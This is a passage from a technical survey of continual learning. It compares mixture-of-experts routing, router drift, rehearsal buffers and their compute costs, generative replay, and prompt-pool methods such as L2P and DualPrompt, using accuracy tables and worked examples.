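Random selection would include the right router 20% of the time with ten tasks and 0.7% with 301, so the routing still works well with 301 tasks. It does get steadily worse as tasks are added, unlike the selection among 44 text tasks, probably because the benchmark splits 1,000 image classes into 301 small groups. Related classes, such as different animals, end up in many separate tasks, and each new task can add more similar-looking classes. The right expert appears more often than the right router because another task's router can also choose it.

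### What CaRE loses without each part

The developers removed or changed parts of CaRE and repeated the 100-task experiment:

| Version | Final accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.3% | |
| One router, widened for each task | 44.0% | −24.3 |
| Task chosen once for all layers | 58.3% | −10.0 |
| No gates, sum of three experts | 61.8% | −6.4 |
| No gates, one expert | 62.1% | −6.1 |
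| One expert per router | 64.1% | −4.2 |
| One router per layer | 67.1% | −1.2 |
| No shared expert | 67.8% | −0.4 |

The largest loss, 24.3 points, comes from replacing the separate routers with a single one that gains an output for each new task. That version also drops the class perceptrons, so the loss combines the effects of removing the separate routers and the first round of selection. CaRE freezes each router once its task is over, and that router never has to score experts added later, whereas the single router has to use the same growing set of scores for old and new tasks.

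Without gates, the class perceptrons choose the experts directly and the model adds the experts' outputs unweighted. Accuracy then falls slightly, from 62.1% to 61.8%, as the number of experts rises from one to three. With gates, three experts per router do much better than one, so the benefit of combining experts depends on the weights. Using 18 experts per router did no better than using three.

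Choosing routers by entropy worked best of the methods tested. The alternatives, such as taking the perceptron with the highest single probability, lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.9 points. Across three other task orders, CaRE's final accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, so most of these losses are much larger than the effect of task order.

### Parameters and inference time

CaRE's developers compared its resource use after 100 tasks with that of six other methods. The table shows four of these and omits L2P and DualPrompt, which learn prompts. EASE, MOS and TUNA all train an adapter for each task but differ in how they combine or merge the adapters, while MIN learns helpful noise to counteract parameter drift.

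| Method | Parameters trained per task (millions) | Parameters added in total (millions) | Inference time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 1.19 | 195.77 | 1,096.89 |
| MOS | 16.14 | 32.27 | 1,116.54 |
| TUNA | 16.82 | 32.58 | 820.19 |
| MIN | 9.23 | 112.41 | 71.13 |
| CaRE | 3.27 | 90.99 | 70.89 |

The last column gives average inference latency, the time taken to answer test inputs, excluding training. CaRE's 71 seconds is too long for a single image, so the figure presumably covers many images. If it covers all 19,849 images in the benchmark's test set, CaRE takes about 3.6 milliseconds per image and EASE about 55.

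Although CaRE is fast, its more accurate version runs all hundred adapters in a layer to choose at most six. The input must pass through each task's adapter before reaching that task's class perceptron and router. An alternative that routes on the original input avoids running every adapter but scores 0.5 points lower.

CaRE's developers say its complexity grows linearly with the number of tasks, but its routers grow quadratically. The router for task t has an output for each of t experts, so the total number of router weights after T tasks is proportional to T(T + 1)/2. For a vision transformer of width 768 with 12 layers, the routers have about 47 million weights after 100 tasks, roughly half of the 91 million that CaRE adds. After 301 tasks, the routers alone would need about 419 million weights, nearly five times the size of the backbone, while one adapter per task would need about 92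 million.

*One Adapter for All* (2026) avoids this growth at inference by using a single adapter for the entire sequence, so the running time doesn't increase with the number of tasks. On ten tasks, changing the adapter's rank from 16 to 256 made almost no difference to final accuracy. This suggests that the adapter has spare capacity on a short sequence, but it doesn't show how well one adapter would work for hundreds of tasks.

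### Router drift

*Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (2024) introduced SEMA, whose experts are adapters. Each adapter has a descriptor that learns the distribution of its inputs. During a new task, a layer gains an adapter only if every existing descriptor classifies the input as unfamiliar. Otherwise, the layer reuses its frozen adapters. A model trained on cats tends to add fewer adapters for dogs than for cars. The number of adapters therefore grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

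SEMA mixes the adapters with a single router that widens as new ones arrive, the design that did badly in CaRE's ablation. On CaRE's 100-task benchmark, SEMA's final accuracy was about half of CaRE's. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason, which is that SEMA sends inputs from early tasks to experts that it added much later and that never trained on such inputs.

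Even if the experts are frozen, a model's output on old inputs can change when a new expert is added, because the router uses a softmax function to turn the experts' scores into shares that sum to 100%. Suppose an old input gives two experts scores of 2 and 1, which become shares of 73% and 27%. A later task adds a third expert, and the router learns to score it from new data only. If the third expert also scores 2 on the old input, the shares become 42%, 16% and 42%. The old experts are unchanged, but the model now gives them less weight and mixes in an unrelated expert.

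Guo and colleagues propose a remedy that stores a summary of each old class, including the mean and variance of the router's inputs and each expert's average share. While learning a new task, the model samples artificial router inputs from these summaries and penalises any departure from the old shares. Experts added after a class was learned have a target share of zero for that class. This penalty alone would bias the router towards old experts, so a second penalty stops the current task from overloading a few experts.

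On ImageNet-R, a set of 200 image classes divided into ten tasks, keeping the old shares raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6%. Adding the second penalty raised it to 79.4%, compared with 78.0% for SEMA. With 20 tasks, the method scored 76.3% and SEMA 74.5%. These gains are small compared with the collapse of the widened router at 100 tasks, and Guo and colleagues did not test beyond 20. Their theoretical upper limit on drift also grows with the square root of the number of old classes, even if the penalty stays equally small.

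*SAME* (2026) isolates the effect of the router in a model that handles images and text. With the first task's experts and internal features frozen, later training could affect that task only through the router. Accuracy on it still fell by up to 2.1% after seven tasks. Router drift can therefore cause forgetting by itself, though its effect is modest over a short sequence.

*Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (2024) avoids drift by adding a separate router for each task, which mixes the outputs of LoRA experts. It freezes some of the experts as training proceeds. The method must then choose the right router. In *Decomposing and Composing* (2026), Fa, Duan and colleagues write that this requires an additional component to identify the task, and that the parts the method adds grow linearly with the number of tasks. Their own method treats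 one LoRA module of rank r as r experts of rank 1, uses a router to select a few of them during training, and merges the result into the main weights after each task. This adds nothing at inference time, but all tasks again share one set of weights, so the method relies on penalizing overlap with earlier LoRA factors, which it must store.

Yin, Dong and colleagues, in *Spectral Mixture-of-Experts for Continual Learning*, address two problems together. One is router drift. The other is interference between experts: when a router activates old and new experts for the same input, their changes to the layer can conflict, even if the old experts are frozen. Their experts store their updates as frequencies, in the way that a sound can be stored as a set of tones, and no two experts may use the same frequency. This guarantees that

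$$\langle \Delta W_m,\Delta W_n\rangle_F=0\qquad (m\neq n)$$

where the product multiplies the two updates entry by entry and adds up the results. As with O-LoRA, this condition is weaker than the one gradient projection enforces, so a new expert can still change the output for an old input if the router activates it.

The router has to prevent that. After each task, Yin and colleagues record which directions the router's inputs occupy and remove those directions from later updates to the router, which is a form of gradient projection. This keeps the scores on old inputs the same, but leaves fewer directions in which the router can learn. The set of frequencies is also finite, which limits how many experts can have their own. Yin and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 11 datasets, too few to show when either limit begins to matter.

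### When additional experts reduce forgetting

Li, Lin and colleagues analyse a simple case exactly in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*. Each of N tasks has its own ideal weights w_n for a linear model with d weights, and the tasks do not share a common solution. In each round, one task arrives at random with s < d examples, the router sends it to one of M experts, and that expert moves to the nearest weights that fit the data. This is the same projection as in plain sequential training, applied only to the chosen expert.

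With a single expert, the expected error over all rounds after T rounds is

$$\frac{r^{T}}{N}\sum_{n}\|w_n\|^2+\frac{1-r^{T}}{N^2}\sum_{n\neq n'}\|w_n-w_{n'}\|^2,\qquad r=1-\frac{s}{d}$$

The first term is the error of a model that has learned nothing, and it disappears as T grows. The second is the average squared distance between the tasks, which remains because one expert cannot fit tasks that require different weights, however long it trains.

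In this model, an expert forgets earlier tasks when the average squared distance between the tasks' ideal weights exceeds the average squared length of those weights. Below that threshold, learning other tasks improves performance on earlier ones. For many tasks whose ideal weights have equal length, the threshold is an average cosine of about 0.5 between them, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Separate experts are therefore most useful when tasks differ strongly.

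With enough experts, each one comes to specialise in a single task. The theorem requires the number of experts, M, to be at least of order N ln N, where N is the number of tasks. For a hundred tasks, that is about 460 experts, ignoring constants. The experts stop changing after about M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. Later rounds cause no forgetting, so average forgetting then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If the experts stop changing at round 50, average forgetting at round 500 is about a tenth of its value at round 50.

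This result holds only if router training stops. Li and colleagues prove that continued updates eventually make all experts' scores nearly equal, so the router can no longer distinguish suitable experts from unsuitable ones. Their method stops updating the router once every expert's score has, at some point, come close to that of the selected expert.

A router can stop learning in this model because the same N tasks keep returning. If every task is new, a single router has to keep changing to send inputs to new experts. CaRE freezes one router per task, which can be seen as stopping each router separately, but it then has to choose among the routers.

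Real tasks built on a pretrained backbone may also need far fewer experts than the theorem requires. *MoTE* (2025) limited the number of adapters on four image datasets and found that one per task was the most accurate, but only by a small margin. On simple tasks, a few adapters did worse than one trained on the first task. When an input came from a task without its own adapter, the available adapters had to represent it jointly, which added noise until there were enough adapters to cover most tasks.

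## Rehearsal of earlier data

Frozen modules protect old tasks, but the model still has to find the right module for each input. Rehearsal keeps all tasks in one set of weights and trains on old and new data together. This trains the model to tell old and new classes apart, which Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, considers a clear advantage over weight penalties and growing architectures. The old data can be stored real examples or examples produced by a generative model. Both become harder to use well as the number of tasks grows.

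### What the buffer holds and how the learner uses it

Experience replay, the basic method, keeps a buffer of M past examples. At each training step the learner draws one batch from the new task and another from the buffer, and lowers both losses together. A common way to fill the buffer is reservoir sampling. The learner saves the first M examples it meets. It saves each later example, the n-th, with probability M/n, overwriting a random slot. An older example, which had a chance M/(n−1) of being in the buffer, is still there with probability

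$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\right)=\frac{M}{n}$$

Every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the learner does not need to know where tasks begin or how long the stream will be.

Dark Experience Replay also stores z, the model's raw output scores for each example at the time of saving. During later tasks it penalises any departure from them:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in\text{buffer}}\,\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2$$

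The saved scores carry more information than a label. For a photograph of a cat, they also record that the model rated a lynx as more likely than a lorry. This extra information helps when only a few examples per task remain. However, the scores become outdated, because those saved during task 3 contain no useful information about classes that first appear in task 50.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) uses the buffer only to check the direction of each training step. It is a cheaper version of the method with which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the accuracy matrix. Their method compares each step with a separate gradient for every earlier task, or 99 gradients at the hundredth task. A-GEM computes a single gradient, g_ref, on a random batch from the buffer. If the new task's gradient g conflicts with it, meaning that their inner product is negative, the learner removes the conflicting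 part:

$$g\ \leftarrow\ g-\frac{g^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}\;g_{\text{ref}}$$

With g = (1, 0) and g_ref = (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6 and the corrected gradient is (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to g_ref. The computation per step stays constant as tasks are added, but the check protects only the average loss on old tasks. A step that badly damages one old task out of 99 can pass if it slightly helps the others.

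### A fixed buffer over a growing sequence

A buffer of constant size gives each task a smaller share as tasks arrive. With 2,000 examples and ten new classes per task, the shares are:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples per class | Classes with no example under reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20 | almost none |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | about 14% |
| 300 | 6.7 | 0.67 | about 51% |

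The values in the last column result from random sampling. A class-balanced buffer would cover every class at 100 tasks, but not at 300 tasks, where it has 2,000 slots for 3,000 classes. These figures apply only when the additional tasks introduce new classes.

*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) identifies batch size as a second limit. If each training step includes 64 rehearsed examples, an old task contributes an average of 6 or 7 of them when there are ten tasks but fewer than one when there are a hundred, so many steps include no examples from a given task.

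Rehearsing small amounts of earlier data can still be surprisingly effective. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that it usually takes more to learn something new than to avoid forgetting it afterwards. The model may memorise the whole buffer, and early researchers worried that this would make it accurate only on the stored examples. *Rehearsal revealed* cites later work that confirmed the memorisation but found that rehearsal still improved accuracy on unseen examples.

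*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task. Deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features with data from that task. On three image benchmarks, a small buffer prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting shrank slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the data. With a small buffer, the network's features still separated the old classes, but its output layer drew the boundaries in the wrong places.

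This happens because the network overfits the stored examples. Late in training, the features of each class's training examples shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. Many boundaries separate these tight clusters perfectly, but most of them cut through the wider spread of real data. The buffer has too few examples to capture that spread, because n examples vary in at most n − 1 directions. In the table above, that is at most 19 directions per class at ten tasks and one at a hundred, while the feature space typically has hundreds.

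Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, any nonzero share of rehearsal keeps old classes linearly separable. Without rehearsal, what remains of an old class lies in directions that training no longer uses, and weight decay (the routine shrinking of weights) erases it exponentially. They suggest correcting the output layer's statistics instead of enlarging the buffer. The gap was smaller when the tester identified the task, and networks that started from a pretrained backbone showed almost no deep forgetting.

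The choice of examples matters too. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that models are less prone to forget examples they learned quickly, and that the mix of quickly and slowly learned examples in the buffer significantly affects how much they forget. Coverage of the earlier tasks matters at least as much. In *RECALL* (2026), a study of robot control, rehearsing all earlier data gave 72.4% success and rehearsing one broad subset gave 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Rehearsing a narrower subset, chosen for its relevance to the new tasks, led to worse performance on the other tasks, and adding EWC did not reliably make up for the missing data.

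### The cost of rehearsing everything

A learner that stores all its data avoids dilution, but the training work grows. If it retrains on everything after each task, task t costs t task-passes, where a task-pass is one round of training on one task's data. The total is

$$1+2+\dots+T=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\approx\frac{T^2}{2}$$

or 55 task-passes for ten tasks and 5,050 for a hundred. The learner can instead train on new data alone most of the time and rehearse the full history only after every K tasks. This reduces the total to about T²/2K, plus one pass over each new task:

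| Tasks | Full rehearsal every time | Full rehearsal every 6 tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 24 | 300 | 84 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 916 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 45,150 | 7,950 | 5.7 |

The ratio levels off near K. Going from 100 to 300 tasks still multiplies the work of periodic rehearsal by nearly nine, because the work grows quadratically with the number of tasks under both schedules.

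Choi measured the compute used on the 24-month stream of changed Wikidata facts. In the periodic method, a rank-64 adapter relearned the entire history every six months, and a rank-8 adapter absorbed the changes in between. This reduced compute 2.5-fold after 12 months and 3.5-fold after 24, close to the predictions in the table. On Llama-3.2-1B, the periodic method took 586 GPU-seconds, compared with 2,062 for monthly full rehearsal with a rank-8 adapter and 2,230 with a rank-72 adapter.

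The saving comes at the expense of retention between rehearsals. Retention averaged 0.973 in the months of full rehearsal and 0.868 in the middle of the six-month windows. Longer intervals made the average over the stream worse:

| Interval between full rehearsals | Task-passes over 24 months | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 132 | 0.943 |
| 6 months | 84 | 0.885 |
| 12 months | 60 | 0.813 |

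Monthly rehearsal averaged 0.979 with the rank-72 adapter but scored below the six-month schedule with the rank-8 adapter. Choi concludes that periodic rehearsal takes less compute but does not perform better. It still requires storing the whole history.

### Storage or compute as the limit

Most continual learning research limits storage but not compute. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue that real systems are limited by compute rather than storage. They estimate that storing CLEAR, a large image benchmark, costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

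They therefore let every method keep all past images but limited the number of training steps at each stage of the stream. In the main experiments, the steps were enough to cover roughly a quarter to a half of the stored data. The baseline sampled past and present images with equal weight for each class and had no other protection against forgetting. The alternatives included more sophisticated ways of choosing examples, penalties for departing from the old model's outputs, and corrections to the output layer. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer steps, so that every method used the same total computation.

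No alternative consistently beat the baseline. Matching the old model's outputs scored about one point lower on two streams built from ImageNet and about nine points lower (26.4% against 35.7%) on a stream of landmark photographs in order of upload. The gap at the end of the landmark stream was 11.4 points with 40 training steps per stage and 3.9 points with 400, which suggests that too few steps caused much of it. Dark Experience Replay would avoid part of this problem because it stores old outputs instead of running the old model again.

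The ranking also held when Prabhu and colleagues divided the landmark stream into 50 and 200 stages and kept the total budget constant. In earlier work on GDumb, the ranking had changed drastically with the number of stages. They attribute the difference to compute, which the earlier tests did not hold constant.

GDumb has historically served as the control for rehearsal methods. *GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, describes a learner that keeps a class-balanced buffer as data arrive and trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone when it has to make predictions. Only the stored examples carry over between tasks, yet GDumb outperformed many methods designed to prevent forgetting. A rehearsal method that cannot beat it gains nothing from learning in sequence. Retraining takes the same amount of compute after every task, so the total grows only linearly with T, but the training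 set for each class shrinks exactly as in the dilution table.

When a learner can store plenty of data and samples uniformly from everything it has seen, the newest task makes up 10% of each batch at ten tasks and 1% at a hundred. With a fixed number of steps, the model then has little opportunity to learn the new task. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that larger stores reduced forgetting but weakened the learning of new tasks on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Sampling only recent data does not solve this, since a learner that trained only on the current stage completely forgot the original ImageNet classes in the tests by Prabhu and colleagues.

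*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) goes further and stores every example, but limits computation to growing no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. The usual objection to keeping all the data is privacy. According to *Continual Learning* (2023), an overview of applications, deleting the data does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes recover training examples from the model.

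### Rehearsal on a schedule

The compute budget goes further if the learner rehearses when forgetting is fastest. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, measured this in a language model with 600 million parameters. The loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps of a new task, and by 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. Their method therefore rehearses often at the start of a task and less often later:

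1. It adds up the distance that the weights move at each training step.
2. The total over a task's first 24 steps counts as one "day".
3. The learner rehearses when the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days, intervals borrowed from studies of human memory.
4. During rehearsal, a penalty also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task. It grows stronger if the weights have recently moved faster than at the start.

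The weights move less later in training, so a "day" lasts more steps. The seventh-day rehearsal came between about step 140 and step 180, depending on the task.

On 15 mixed language tasks, FOREVER's widening schedule scored 42.5, compared with 40.9 for even spacing and 37.2 for narrowing intervals with the same amount of rehearsal. Intervals that double (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) scored 42.3, so the exact intervals taken from human memory hardly matter. Measuring intervals in training steps instead of weight movement gave 41.3. Most of the benefit comes from storing examples at all. On a sequence of 15 classification tasks, plain fine-tuning ended at 36.0, simply mixing in stored examples at 65.1, and FOREVER at 69.4.

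Feng and colleagues then shuffled these two sequences together into a single 30-task sequence and compared four methods that all rehearse stored data. VBM uses similar widening intervals but counts them in steps, AIMMerging repeatedly merges versions of the model during training, and Recurrent-KIF identifies and fuses the parameters that hold each task's knowledge. In the table, backward transfer is again the change in a task's score since the model learned it, and the last column is calculated from the previous two.

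| Method | Final score, mean of the two 15-task sequences | Final score, 30 tasks | Backward transfer, 30 tasks | Score just after learning, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent-KIF | 53.7 | 24.7 | −15.0 | 39.2 |
| AIMMerging | 54.5 | 26.1 | −11.6 | 37.3 |
| VBM | 54.7 | 26.7 | −12.8 | 39.1 |
| FOREVER | 55.8 | 27.9 | −10.8 | 38.3 |

FOREVER kept its lead, but every method lost about half its score. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated forgetting, which explains only part of it. By the same calculation, scores just after learning were 59 to 60 in the shorter sequences. About 21 points of FOREVER's 28-point decline come from learning new tasks less well, and about 7 from forgetting more. The results do not show whether the adapter had lost plasticity, lacked capacity, or spent too much of its training on old data.

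The method stores 2% of each task, or about 20 examples, so its buffer grows with the sequence. This prevents dilution, but total computation again grows quadratically with the number of tasks. Each rehearsal makes two passes over the whole buffer, processing 1,160 examples at task 30 and 3,960 at task 100, while a new task has only 1,000 examples.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts rehearsal to measured forgetting instead of using fixed intervals. While a language model continues pretraining on new text, the method compares the model's loss on old data with the original model's loss and rehearses more when the gap widens. It needs no tests for particular skills, but it detects only forgetting that raises the loss on the available old data.

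### When the model writes its own past data

Generative rehearsal replaces the buffer with a model that imitates earlier data. Deep Generative Replay trains a separate generator network alongside the network that solves the tasks. A language model can do both jobs. LAMOL, an early example, trains on the text it generates as if it were real data. Zhang and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before each new task, have it write 300 sequences, and then train the new model to reproduce the copy's full set of next-word probabilities on those sequences. Over 100 tasks, this added 9.5 to 19.3 percentage points to final accuracy on average.

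Generating rehearsal examples avoids storing old data, but with a fixed sample size, each earlier task still gets fewer examples as tasks accumulate. By the hundredth task, a sample of 300 sequences includes about three for each earlier task, which originally had 50 or 100 question-and-answer pairs. A larger sample would take longer to train on, or displace new material if total training is fixed. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which generated examples took 59 places in a fixed training allocation. Compared with random replay of the same size, they reduced forgetting on held-out tasks from 5.0% to 3.5%, but also reduced the gain on the new task from 0.98 to 0.49 points.

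Errors can also compound. After task 3, the model learns about task 1 from examples it generated after task 2, which already contain mistakes. If each round of generation preserves 99% of the model's knowledge of a task, 91% remains after nine further tasks and 37% after 99. At 95%, 63% and 0.6% remain. Stored examples do not degrade this way because the model always returns to the originals. Marek and colleagues taught a small model four arithmetic tasks without forgetting, but it had gone through only three rounds of generation, too few for slow decay to show.

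Marek and colleagues also found a case where rehearsing the wrong data did harm. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's original training data are not public, so they rehearsed text from another model's training set. With the ordinary training objective of predicting the next word, this caused more forgetting than no rehearsal, and the model may have been learning a new distribution of text on top of Verilog. When they instead penalised changes in the model's predictions on the same text, forgetting almost disappeared. The penalty worked equally well on text resembling the pretraining data, which the model generated when prompted with only the marker that opens a text.

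### When rehearsal increases forgetting

Rehearsal can increase forgetting even when the replayed examples are real and noise-free. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for the linear model in which training on each task projects the weights onto that task's solution set.

Rehearsing earlier data can increase the error on earlier tasks, as a small example shows. Suppose there are three inputs, a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and c = (0, 1, 0). Input a is perpendicular to c, while b overlaps with both. The first 99 of 100 tasks all contain a, one of them also contains b, and the last contains only c. The weights (0, 0.71, −0.71) solve every task, and training starts from zero weights. Without rehearsal, learning c causes an error only on b, and the average error over the 99 earlier tasks is 0.0017. If the learner rehearses b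 during the last task, the error on b disappears, but the correction also changes the weight that a depends on. The error on a becomes 0.125 in all 99 tasks. Rehearsing both a and b would have prevented any error.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues show that rehearsing one badly chosen example can keep forgetting constant when it would otherwise vanish as 1/T. They also construct pairs of tasks for which rehearsing randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. For two tasks, rehearsal does not increase forgetting on average if the smallest angle between their solution sets is at least 45 degrees, and it never increases forgetting if there is none without rehearsal.

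The effect also appears in a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. When the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, rehearsal always helped. When it learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, storing two examples increased forgetting, and rehearsal helped only with four or more. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that the similar shapes of 0 and 6 make the result sensitive to which examples the learner stores. The harm was small and occurred only with tiny buffers, but a fixed buffer holds fewer examples per task as the number of tasks grows. In the earlier calculation, it held fewer than seven per task at T = 300.

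The timing and order of rehearsal also matter. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compares mixing old examples into the new task with revisiting the old tasks one by one afterwards. In linear models with equal memory for each task, revisiting old tasks afterwards leads to less forgetting when tasks are dissimilar. In deep networks, a hybrid of the two beat ordinary mixing. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that rehearses all its past data, and finds that learning the tasks with the strongest signal first helps it learn the weaker ones and can keep it from forgetting them.

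*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) found that a reinforcement learning agent lost much of its skill on one task even with an unlimited buffer of past experience. The agent has a world model, which learns to predict its surroundings, and an actor, which learns to behave by practising in episodes that the world model generates. After four tasks, the agent retained between 0.79 and 0.96 of its skill on three of them, but 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs on the other, a maze called SimpleCrossing. The stored experience trains the actor only indirectly, through the generated episodes, so keeping the data does not guarantee that the actor continues to practise every task.

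## Prompt pools

Prompt methods freeze the whole backbone and store what they learn from each task in prompts, which are short sequences of learned input vectors. Unlike rehearsal, they don't keep old data or a model that imitates it. Language-model researchers developed prompts as an efficient way to adapt a frozen model to a single task. With a sequence of tasks, the model must also choose among several prompts, and that choice becomes less reliable as tasks accumulate.

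### L2P step by step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, introduced the first such method, L2P. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers a summary of the whole image. The pool contains M prompts of five tokens each, and every prompt has a key, a vector of the same length as the summary. L2P handles each image in four steps:

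1. The frozen backbone processes the image without any prompt. The resulting summary is the query, q(x).
2. L2P measures the cosine distance γ between the query and every key, and selects the N prompts with the nearest keys.
3. It places the selected prompts in front of the image's own tokens and runs the backbone again.
4. A classifier predicts the class from the average of the outputs at the prompt positions.

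During training, L2P also updates the selected prompts, their keys and the classifier to minimise

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{s\in\text{selected}}\gamma\big(q(x),k_s\big)$$

The first term is the classification error. The second pulls the selected keys towards the query, so that similar images select the same prompts. An image's query never changes because it comes from the frozen backbone, but the keys and prompts do, and a later task can overwrite a prompt that an earlier task relies on.

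L2P can discourage repeated use of the same prompts with a diversity penalty. Suppose the distances to four keys are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, and L2P selects two prompts. Without the penalty, it would choose prompts 1 and 3. The penalty multiplies each distance by how often L2P chose that prompt in earlier tasks. If those shares are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, the products are 0.12, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, so L2P trains prompts 2 and 3 on the new task instead. At test time, L2P uses the unweighted distances.

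Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method on a sequence of five unrelated image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers:

| Version of L2P | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.1% | 4.6 |
| No diversity penalty | 62.3% | 17.8 |
| Average of each prompt as its key | 58.3% | 20.5 |
| One prompt for all tasks | 52.0% | 26.6 |

L2P can run without knowing where one task ends and the next begins, but the diversity penalty needs that information. Accuracy on very different tasks is therefore 19 points lower without task boundaries. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, L2P reached 83.8% accuracy without the penalty, compared with 90.9% for training on all the data at once. Its pool had only ten prompts, of which it used five for each image, and the tasks shared nearly all of them.

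### DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt

*DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the prompts by purpose. One shared prompt serves every task and acts in the first two layers of the backbone. Each task also has a single key and its own prompt, which acts in layers three to five. Because the current task is known during training, DualPrompt doesn't have to select a prompt, and it trains the shared prompt, the task's own prompt and key, and the classifier. At test time, it uses the task prompt whose key is nearest to the query.

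The backbone is frozen, and each task's prompt and key stop changing when the task ends. The shared prompt and the classifier keep changing, so some forgetting is still possible. Each task's prompt and key add 46,848 parameters, so a hundred tasks add about 4.7 million, or 5% of the size of the backbone.

On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, a frozen backbone with a trained classifier and no prompts scored 27.0%. Adding only the shared prompt raised this to 63.9%, adding only the separate prompts raised it to 66.9%, and adding both raised it to 68.1%, so either kind of prompt alone gave most of the gain.

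CODA-Prompt, published in 2023, replaces selection with a weighted combination. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning*, describe how it builds a prompt for each image from a set of components P_n:

$$p(x)=\sum_{n}\alpha_n P_n,\qquad \alpha_n=\text{sim}\big(q(x)\odot a_n,\;k_n\big)$$

CODA-Prompt weights each prompt component by the similarity between its key k_n and the query, after a learned vector a_n emphasises some entries of the query over others. These weights change smoothly with the keys, so the classification error trains the components and keys together. In L2P and DualPrompt, a key is either selected or not, so the classification error cannot train the keys and only the matching term does. CODA-Prompt also keeps its backbone frozen.

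### How often the model selects the wrong prompt

Selection accuracy is the share of test inputs that receive their own task's prompt. After one task it is 100%, since there is only one prompt to choose. In *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that DualPrompt's selection accuracy on ImageNet-R fell steadily, to below 50% by the tenth task. Random choice among ten prompts would give 10%, so the keys contain some information about the task.

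There are two likely reasons. The query comes from a backbone that was not trained on the tasks, and the classes in a task are usually chosen at random, so a single key cannot represent a task that contains, say, a violin, a flamingo and a pizza.

Tu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys*, measured how much accuracy falls when a model uses the wrong prompt. In their version of DualPrompt, 45.2% of ImageNet-R test images received the right prompt, and accuracy on these was 79.3%. Accuracy on the rest was 62.1%, but rose to 88.7% when the researchers gave them the right prompt. Giving every image the right prompt would therefore raise overall accuracy from about 70% to 84.5%.

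This gain overstates the harm of choosing the wrong prompt, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, because supplying the right prompt also tells the model which task an image belongs to. Identifying the task is half the problem in class-incremental learning. The model even classified the corrected images more accurately than those that had received the right prompt from the start.

In other experiments, choosing the wrong prompt reduced accuracy much less. When Wang and colleagues tested DualPrompt on ImageNet-R, it selected the right task prompt for 55.8% of images, and perfect selection raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 72.0%. They suggest that the shared prompt helps even when the task prompt is wrong, and that wrongly chosen prompts tend to come from similar tasks.

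Gao and colleagues' results suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that choosing the wrong prompts did little harm because the prompts were nearly interchangeable. The researchers tested each of DualPrompt's ten sets of task prompts on all ten tasks. The first set scored 63.8%, the other nine scored between 66.9% and 68.9%, and DualPrompt with its normal selection scored 69.0%. Perfect selection would have added little. Averaged equally over the tasks, accuracy was 69.6% with each task's own prompts and 68.7% with the ninth task's prompts used for every image.

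### Prompt collapse

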